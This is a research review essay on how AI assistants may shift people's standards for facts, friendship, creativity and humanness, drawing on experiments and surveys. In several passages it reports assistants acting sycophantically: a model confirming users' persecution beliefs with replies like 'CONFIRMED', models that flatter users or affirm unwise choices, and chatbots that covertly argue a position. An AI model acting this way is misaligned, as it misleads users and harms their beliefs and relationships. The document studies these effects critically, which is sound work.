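One group of severe cases comes close to showing a change in what users accept as proof. Users who suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them asked Claude about it over dozens of exchanges. Claude replied in terms such as "CONFIRMED", and the users treated each confirmation as proof. But they already had the suspicion, and might have accepted agreement from anyone. A single conversation also can't show what they would have accepted as proof a year earlier. And the description of these cases is a model's summary, a kind of source that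 Sharma and colleagues warn was not always faithful.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, and to those in which the user had actually adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings would therefore count distorted beliefs as a success. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

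### Learning a machine's bias

Experiments can test whether an AI's answers change how people judge later cases by themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of new sets as more sad.

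Another 50 people then worked with the classifier. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Before these trials, they had called 49.9% of sets more sad. In the first answers they gave on each trial, before seeing the AI's, that share averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

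This controlled experiment shows that an AI can move the line between two categories, at least within a session. It doesn't establish how, since participants may have lowered their threshold for "sad", begun to see the same faces as sadder, or learned to anticipate the AI.

Glickman and Sharot also varied whose answers people saw and whose answers they thought they saw. The table gives the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer.

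| | Told the answers came from an AI | Told they came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Answers from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The label influenced people more than the answers did. People deferred to human answers nearly three times as often when they thought an AI had produced them. This suggests that people already give a claim some weight because an AI made it, at least in a task where a machine might well outperform a person. The experiment doesn't show whether using assistants has increased that weight.

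People can learn accuracy as well as bias from a machine. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised the average bias in their estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users how much an assistant has affected them is therefore a poor way to detect a harmful influence.

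In a further experiment, the image generator Stable Diffusion drew White men in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager. After seeing such pictures, people were more biased toward White men when they chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. The pictures may have changed their idea of a typical financial manager or their belief about who holds the job.

### Writing with an opinionated model

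An assistant can also influence people while they put their own views into words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the first large experiment on this, in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

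Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that writers' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions moved people more than reading ready-made arguments did, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports.

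In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a continuation whenever the writer paused, typically for two seconds. Writers often began to evaluate the suggestion before they had worked out an idea of their own, and then built on the suggestion. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. Writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

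People may make little use of that option. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. An AI model turned these into a new paragraph, which the participants were asked to edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly lightly. Some of the paragraphs will have been accurate already, so the low rate of editing doesn't prove that participants were careless.

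All of these experiments concern opinions. No source could settle whether felons should vote, so a writer can change her mind about it without changing her standard for facts. The editing results still give a reason to study whether users doing factual work count a text as checked because they could have corrected it. Users who do may sincerely report that they still check everything.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

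On the social network X, users can ask the built-in assistant Grok about any post, and the answer appears publicly below their question. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 such requests from March to May 2025. About 18% asked Grok to verify something, and a further 12.5% involved a debate, with questions such as "Who is right?" Most of the users (77%) asked Grok only once in the sample.

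Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, however, their response depended on their party, so it mattered to them which AI had done the checking.

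AI assistants often give little evidence when people ask them whether something is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, most of them some form of "is this true?" Of the answers they analysed, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence, so about 70% gave readers no specific source with which to repeat the check.

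This evidence bears most directly on the standard for calling something a fact, but it describes what Grok provides, not what users accept. Some users may read a vague answer and then look for a source, while others never wanted one. Wack and Warren had a Claude model code the requests, and it classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users in the spot-checked requests had tagged Grok only to mock the poster. Users who ask sincerely evidently still think that a doubtful claim needs checking, so if their category of fact has changed, it has changed in what they count as a check.

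Users may also rely on Grok because they have reasonably judged it to be accurate. Renault and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In one version of their study, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. In the version that Wack and Warren cite, with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. A user who noticed that Grok agrees with professionals nearly as often as they agree with one another could trust it more without lowering her standard.

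Some evidence suggests that Grok is replacing Community Notes, a more demanding kind of check on X. Contributors write corrections with links to sources, and a note appears under a post only if enough of them rate it helpful. According to the news site Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the earlier trend. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but did not claim that Grok caused it. The earlier trend was based on the previous three months, which is weak support for a causal claim.

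People did not check everything before they had AI assistants. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84% had no Community Note at all, and only 3.3% displayed one. Without Grok, people would probably have had to guess whether most of these posts were accurate.

### How far an assistant can move a belief

People might accept an assistant's claims with less scrutiny partly because they argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so participants in the experiments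 may have seen little point in arguing.

Persuasion works for false claims too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so these people still responded to evidence. The conversations that promoted a conspiracy also had little effect on participants' mock social media posts. Perhaps people need more support for a claim to repeat it in public than to lean towards it in private.

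The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before being randomly assigned to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

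The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the message. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

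This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could easily change users' minds on a chosen issue without their noticing. It is much weaker evidence about users' standards for what counts as a fact, because everyone in the study used an assistant for the full twelve weeks, so the comparison could not detect a change that both versions of the assistant caused. An assistant also has more chances to influence these standards than to influence views on a single issue. Universal basic income came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, whereas a user applies some standard of evidence every time she asks a factual question.

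Velez and colleagues found that average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks, before the persuasion began. The rise is small, the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and trust is a belief about the assistant rather than a standard for what counts as a fact. Still, researchers studying such standards could begin by testing whether people who come to trust an assistant more also start to ask it for fewer sources.

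### Whether shared models make people reason alike

If many people rely on the same few assistants, their reasoning may converge. Guingrich and colleagues argue that an update to one popular model could move a whole population's beliefs in one direction. The co-writing experiments support part of this argument, because people who wrote with the same biased assistant moved towards the same position. But the experiments show only that opinions converged on one question, and people can reach the same opinion by different reasoning.

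The argument also depends on popular assistants giving similar answers. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

Assistants can make people within each group more alike while moving the groups further apart. Suppose two groups give average answers of −5 and +5 on some scale. The first group uses an assistant that answers −20, and the second uses one that answers +20. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards their assistant's answer, the averages become −8 and +8. Differences within each group shrink by a fifth, but the gap between the averages grows from 10 to 16.

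Convergence can also be an improvement, because everyone who learns from an accurate algorithm moves closer to the truth and therefore usually closer to one another. But the group may lose the independence of its members' judgements, which is one reason to trust their agreement. If three people each check a claim separately and each is right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three ask the same assistant, which is also right 80% of the time, and repeat its answer, the chance is 20%. Someone who calls a claim a fact when three people confirm it may have kept the same standard, but it now protects her much less against error.

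## Evidence on who or what counts as a friend

Some people already call an assistant a friend. They may have found that it does what they always expected of a friend, or their expectations of friends may have changed. Only the second would be a category shift. Two research teams have randomly assigned people to different assistants and followed them for several weeks. Neither team asked people to sort cases into friends and others, so the results need interpretation.

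### How many people call an AI a friend

Elon University (2026) announced in September that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI, and that about a third of these consider it a friend. The 27% is based on a broad definition. The university's full report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including romantic chat and company when lonely but also amusement. Two thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, and only a fifth had used it when lonely.

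Of the 1,000 people who qualified, 31% said they considered AI a friend, 53% said they did not, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. That 31% is about 8% of adult internet users.

The same people had answered a similar question earlier in the survey. According to the question tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published with the report, 45% called AI just a tool, 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. So the share who placed AI in or near the category of friend was 17% on the earlier question and 31% on the direct question about friendship. One reason for the difference may be that the earlier question offered "tool" as an alternative. Another may be that the direct question was number 66, after respondents had considered whether AI understands them, cares about them and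 gives them the support they need.

Among the heaviest users, 29% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante", compared with 10% of moderate users. Heavy use may lead people to see the assistant as a friend, or people who already see it that way may use it more.

The written answers suggest that people also disagree about what friendship requires. One person in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection called AI a friend because it understands, advises and "does not judge me". Another saw similarities to friendship but objected that AI gains nothing from being helped, and that "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships". Both may have held these views for decades, so their answers are not evidence that either has changed their mind.

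Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have a close human friend. In most countries, young people most often rated their AI companionship as medium. Gallup warned against comparing these ratings with those for human friendships because young people may expect different things of each. Someone who rates both highly may therefore be judging them by different standards.

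### When an assistant acts more like a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested how people respond when an assistant behaves as if it wants a relationship. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Adding the vector made Llama-3.1-70B joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users had little success talking the model out of the behaviour the vector produced, though they can often talk a model out of a personality set by a written instruction.

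The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five vector strengths, from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

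Every Friday, people in the main trial placed their assistant on a scale from 0, "more like a tool", to 100, "more like a friend". Those with a relationship-seeking model placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" than those with a relationship-avoiding one. This gap appeared by the first measurement, after one week, and did not change significantly afterwards. Discussing personal matters added 5.7 points and memory added 3.0. On average, people still saw their assistant as more of a tool than a friend.

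People could easily have given these answers without changing their idea of friendship. The groups were rating assistants that behaved very differently, and one that jokes and asks how you are has more of the features of a friend than one that only gives information. The 14.5 points also compare warm models with cold ones, so part of the gap may exist because the cold models moved people's answers towards "tool".

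More warmth did not always raise the friend ratings, which peaked when Kirk and colleagues added the vector at half strength and were lower at full strength. People apparently did not count an assistant as a friend just because it was friendly.

To detect a change in who or what participants counted as a friend, the researchers would have had to ask about people too. They came closest with the Lubben scale, a questionnaire that counts the relatives and friends someone can confide in or call on for help. If participants had started using "friend" more loosely, those counts might have risen. But relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on a combined score for social connectedness and loneliness (0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10). This is only weak evidence against a shift, because people may count their friends from habit without applying a standard.

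The effects reached beyond the particular assistant. After the four weeks, people who had used a relationship-seeking model scored 4.9 points higher, out of 100, on questions about whether AI assistants are really conscious, feel emotions and know that they exist. Most participants still thought AI assistants were not conscious. The questions were about AI assistants in general, although people may have pictured the one they knew.

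Among people who had only one session, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people extend their view of one AI to AI in general only after repeated conversations. However, they questioned the single-session group a month after its conversation and the main group straight after its last one, so a single conversation may have had an effect that faded within the month.

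People may have changed their beliefs about AI, or they may have loosened what they count as conscious. Asking them whether bees and crabs are conscious would help to separate these explanations, because chatting with a warm assistant doesn't teach people anything new about those animals.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

Over the four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but became more reluctant to stop. They found these models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and faster among people with relationship-seeking models. These people also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional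 and social health showed no measurable benefit from using the models.

Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the assistant, and people are often sorry when something ends. Either way, these users' later wish for more AI company is a doubtful guide to how much they value it.

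The experiment doesn't show which part of the models' behaviour mattered. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. At strengths slightly beyond those used in the trial, its sycophancy score was 37% at the cold end and 89% at the warm end. People may have seen the model as a friend partly because it agreed with them.

### When friends seem to fall short

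In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied only the assistant's sycophancy. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone.

Three single-session studies came first. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what support they would want from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted much more understanding and validation from people than from an AI, but about the same amount of information from both. In another, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the assistants, and those with the sycophantic one felt that it gave them more understanding and validation, which participants in the first study had wanted mainly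 from people.

In the third study, 592 people talked to an assistant and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or romantic partner. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 standard deviations). Both effects were larger when they imagined a friend or relative than when they imagined a partner.

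The main study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and others had no assistant. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

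The gap in feeling understood was narrower mostly because people rated the assistant higher. How understood they felt by other humans did not differ significantly between the groups. As in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people may have come to see the assistant as more like a friend without changing what they expect of friends.

The lower satisfaction is more interesting because it concerns people, not the assistant. If friends behaved as before and users were less satisfied with them, the users' standard must have risen. Survey researchers would call this a beta change if people had only recalibrated their scale, or a gamma change if they had also redefined what good company is. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and found that the narrower gap in feeling understood statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. That analysis is weaker evidence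 than the randomised comparison, because anyone who felt less understood by their friends for some other reason would have both a narrower gap and less satisfaction.

There are also reasons to doubt that the standard rose. If people had begun to demand more understanding from friends, they should have reported feeling less understood by them, but any such fall was too small to detect. Users' social lives may also have actually got worse. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-centred than the neutral one's, and its users were more inclined to act on it. Acting on that advice, for example by refusing to help a friend, may well have made their conversations less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation in a separate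 study of 1,099 people, where a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

The study also doesn't show how either assistant compares with having none, because the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, and satisfaction was measured in the weekly ones. The neutral assistant might have improved people's social lives while the sycophantic one had no effect. The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. This is the best experimental evidence so far that assistants change what people expect of friends, but it falls well short of establishing that they do.

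The two experiments also had conflicting results on how relationships with an assistant develop. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants as the weeks passed, while Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood. Kirk's participants often discussed policy and Ibrahim's always discussed personal problems, but this can't fully explain the conflict, because the decline occurred in every condition of Kirk's trial. The different underlying models may matter more.

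### How substitution could change the category

Substitution begins when an assistant takes over something that friends used to do. An early stage may be the user's feeling that she has talked a problem through enough. If she has already discussed a quarrel with her assistant, she has less reason to call a friend about it. The assistant has then replaced a friend as her listener for that evening, even if she still thinks of it as a tool.

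Her standard for friends could then rise by comparison. Imagine that she judges how well people understand her against the average of her recent conversations. Her friends understand her at 6 out of 10 and the assistant, in her view, at 9. If a share k of her conversations are with the assistant, then

standard = 6(1 − k) + 9k = 6 + 3k

With no assistant, her friends meet the standard. Once half of her conversations are with the assistant, the standard rises to 7.5, and her friends fall short by 1.5 points even though they have not changed. If this disappointment leads her to confide in the assistant more, k rises and her friends fall further short. She may stop counting some of them as close friends, much as people grew stricter about what they called "blue" when blue dots became more common.

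On this account the change would be reversible, because her standard would fall again if she used the assistant less. The change would also occur only if she compared her friends with the assistant, and she may not, just as most people don't think less of their friends' arithmetic because they own a calculator.

Substitution could also change which features count towards friendship. A friend listens, gives advice, turns up at the hospital and sometimes needs help. If the assistant does most of the listening, a user may stop expecting it of friends, just as many passengers have stopped expecting taxi drivers to know every street. Turning up and needing help would then matter more, and the assistant would be further from counting as a friend. Alternatively, because the assistant listens to her every day, she may come to associate friendship mainly with listening and less with being needed.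 The assistant would then come closer to counting as a friend, as would a neighbour who listens but never asks for anything.

These possibilities have opposite effects on how she sorts people, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them. A first step would be to repeat the study of what support people want from humans and from AI, with the same respondents before and after several months of AI use. If users came to want less understanding from their friends, they would probably be giving understanding less weight in deciding who counts as a friend. If they wanted as much as before but were harder to satisfy, their standard for understanding would have risen.

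### A year with an AI companion

Three or four weeks may be too short for this kind of change. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 still used chatbots, and in both surveys they described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords.

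Among 331 people, the share whose keywords described a supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%, a gain of 7 people, and the share whose keywords described a tool, assistant or system fell from 43.8% to 40.5%, a loss of 11. The change was larger when a language model applied a broader classification, with the number of people who mentioned companionship of any kind rising from 173 to 217. But people also mentioned more kinds of use at the follow-up, so fuller answers may explain part of the rise.

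Half of Zhang and colleagues' original sample had already used the service for more than a year when the study began. If people form their view of a chatbot within a week, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests, Zhang and colleagues started too late to observe it. They also lost 63% of the sample, and the most intensive users were less likely to return to the study.

Some of the results fit the substitution account. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how many had initially come for companionship. At the follow-up, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and this largely accounted for their lower well-being. But the study measured time with others only at the follow-up, so it can't show which came first. People may have turned to chatbots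 because they had fewer people to see.

The public expects AI to replace more human contact than these studies have found. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a separate Elon survey in which 69% of American adults think AI will weaken bonds between people a lot or somewhat. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in time spent with others over three weeks. In the survey of companion users, 59% preferred talking to friends and family, and 11% preferred talking to AI.

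### A friend that feels nothing

Users can call an assistant a friend without thinking that it has feelings. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes, and sorted them statistically into five groups. The group closest to the AI, 6.5% of the sample, scored almost 7 out of 7 for feeling in tune with it and enriched by it. Nearly two thirds of this group had given the AI an intimate role such as friend, partner or sibling. Yet the group's average score for whether the AI could feel things such as joy or fear was 3.94, just below the midpoint.

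These users call the AI a friend but don't credit it with feelings. They may never have thought of feelings as a condition of friendship, since all their earlier friends were human and the question didn't come up. They may have once thought of feelings as a condition and since dropped it, which would be a category shift. Or they may be using "friend" loosely. A single survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

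The same data are a problem for any scale that runs from "tool" to "friend". The people who felt closest to their AI also valued its usefulness most, at 6.95 out of 7. If closeness and usefulness rise together, a person who moves her slider towards "friend" may find the assistant as much of a tool as before.

The word "attachment" may also overstate the relationship. Psychologists developed attachment theory to describe infants and their caregivers. In this theory, as Sahandi and Banks explain, someone close serves as a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to face the world. Sadness that a month of conversations is over meets neither condition, and people can feel the same about a television series. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their assistant. This behaviour is harder to dismiss than a questionnaire answer, but it could be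 politeness, which people showed to machines long before they had AI companions. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, which suggests more than politeness, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

### Neither alive nor an object

People may also leave the category of friend as it is and make a new one for machines, a possibility that research on children raised decades ago. In the 1920s, the psychologist Jean Piaget found that children judged whether something was alive largely by whether it moved by itself. When Sherry Turkle interviewed children about computers and electronic toys for *The Second Self* (1984), they argued instead about whether a toy could think, feel or cheat. Children apparently relied less on movement and more on psychology than before, which would be a shift in the category "alive". The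 comparison is loose, because the objects and the interviewers' questions had also changed. Turkle later found that children placed robotic pets such as Furbies between alive and not alive.

Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children and teenagers play with a humanoid robot called Robovie until an experimenter put it in a closet over its objections. Most of the participants said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend, but also that people could buy and sell it. No familiar category allows both, and Kahn and colleagues suggested that such robots might belong to a new one between living beings and objects.

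Adults who use companion apps may already have a category of this kind. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of Replika and Character.AI talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the users began to see the plain chatbot more as they saw their own companion. They may have learned from their own app what an AI companion is and then applied that idea to the plain chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to act as an AI companion, which will have made it easier for users to see the two as alike.

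The 15% of Elon's companion users who found the question of friendship "more complicated" may also have a separate category in mind. Someone with such a category would probably place the assistant near the middle of a slider from "tool" to "friend", so her answer would look the same as that of someone who regards it as half a friend.

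## Evidence on what counts as creative work and as distinctively human

People can enjoy a picture without knowing who made it, but many want to know before they call it creative. How they classify a machine's best pictures therefore depends on how much they think a maker's intention matters to creativity, a question philosophers disagreed about before chatbots existed. The category "human" may be changing too. In some experiments, news about AI changed which traits people thought were essential to being human. In others, an emotionally skilled machine made participants see other people as less human.

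### Does creativity require an intention?

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires originality and effectiveness. Many philosophers add that the maker must have acted on a conscious intention. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) takes one of the strongest arguments for this condition from the philosopher Berys Gaut. He argues that if you knock over some paints and they happen to form a beautiful, original painting on a canvas, you were not creative, because the painting was pure luck. Other philosophers add that calling people creative praises them, and people don't deserve praise for things they aren't responsible for.

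The spilled paint shows that accidents don't count as creative, but not that creativity requires an intention, because some results are neither accidental nor intended. Peter Langland-Hassan gives the example of a guitar tuned to an open chord, which harmonises whenever someone strums it. He thinks training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that experience tunes a songwriter, whose best work may come from the subconscious.

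One could object that somebody meant the guitar to sound like that, and some philosophers credit an AI's creativity to the people who program and prompt it. Pearson and colleagues reply that neither group can foresee what the system will produce. Foresight seems a weak test, since a photographer who waits for lightning can't foresee her picture either.

They propose that creativity is an ability. To call a maker creative is to infer that it is organised so that it can produce new, valuable and surprising things repeatedly, and not at random. A stated intention and a long record of good work are both good evidence of this ability. The three accounts classify cases differently.

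| Case | Only the product matters | The maker must intend it | The maker must be able to do it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone spills paint and it forms a fine picture | Creative | Not creative | Not creative |
| A beginner sets out to write a good poem and succeeds once, by luck | Creative | Creative, if the aim is enough | Not creative |
| An image generator keeps producing original pictures | Creative | Not creative, if it has no conscious aims | Creative |

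The choice of account of creativity also determines what has changed when someone begins to call an image generator creative. If she used to require an intention and no longer does, her category has shifted. If she always cared about ability and took intention as a sign of it, she has only learned something about a new kind of maker. Pearson and colleagues suggest that appeals to intention may once have matched how people used the word and no longer do. If they are right that creativity is an ability, the category may not have moved, even though this change in usage sounds like a category shift.

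A sorting task could separate these possibilities if it included lucky beginners and other human cases. Someone who no longer requires an intention because she now judges only the product should also be more willing to credit the person who spilled the paint with creative work.

Pearson and colleagues also want a theory of creativity to broadly fit how people currently use the word. This is reasonable for a theory of an ordinary concept, but when usage changes, it favours the later category over the earlier one. If AI companies' advertising persuaded people to drop the intention requirement, a theory built this way would drop it too.

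### Counting "creative AI"

To show that usage is changing, Pearson and colleagues counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's collection of books and in News on the Web, a collection of online newspapers and magazines. They compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". The use of "creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017, and it also rose recently in the news collection.

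They acknowledge that some of these phrases may come from writers who deny that AI can be creative, or who are only describing the debate, and they don't treat the counts as proof. A phrase can become more common without taking on a new meaning or even reflecting a new opinion, since people have also written far more about AI of every kind. If "creative" comes before 100 of 10,000 mentions of AI in one year and 1,000 of 100,000 some years later, the phrase has become ten times as common, although writers are no more inclined to call AI creative. Dividing by all mentions of AI would correct for this, but comparing the phrase with "creative painter" does not. "Creative AI" can also mean AI for creative work, much as "creative software" means software for designers.

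Both plotted series end in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. Most people had not used a chatbot before then, so assistants can't have caused the rise. Earlier image generators, news coverage and marketing are more likely causes. The book search averages each year with the three years on either side, so a rise that appears to begin in 2017 may have begun as late as 2020.

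Liu (2026), in *AI Virtue*, examined the language of creativity in 553 journal articles on AI from 2024. The articles are recent enough, but a single year can't show whether that language has changed, and scholars who write about AI may not use the word "creativity" as other people do.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly, but the choice of word still matters. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked AI practitioners and members of the public whether AI models can be creative and whether they can generate art, and the answers to the two questions differed. Researchers who asked about creativity one year and art the next could therefore mistake that difference for a change in opinion.

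Pearson and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Moruzzi, in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity. The two ratings tended to rise together. This correlation fits the view that intention counts towards creativity, but people impressed by a machine may rate it highly on everything.

### Moving the line to keep machines out

When a machine acquires an ability that people had thought of as human, they can include the machine in the category or redefine the category to exclude it. Psychologists use the term "contrast effect" for a shift in judgement away from a comparison case. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began to suspect such an effect when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing the news tended to turn to what AI still could not do.

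Santoro and Monin tested the idea in five studies with 5,111 people. Simmons (2023) describes the main steps in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. The researchers first listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of these, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 human attributes is to being human.

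People who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than did people who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. Further studies tested whether readers were responding to any humanlike thing or guessing what the researchers hoped to find, and in the last one, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect. People did not rate the attributes that humans share with AI as less essential, though the researchers had expected them to.

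This looks like a change in feature weights. People did not downgrade logic and language, but these attributes must have lost relative weight. Suppose people first rate all 20 attributes 5, so the 10 shared ones have half the total weight. If the distinctive ones rise to 5.5, the shared ones have 50 of 105 points, or about 48%.

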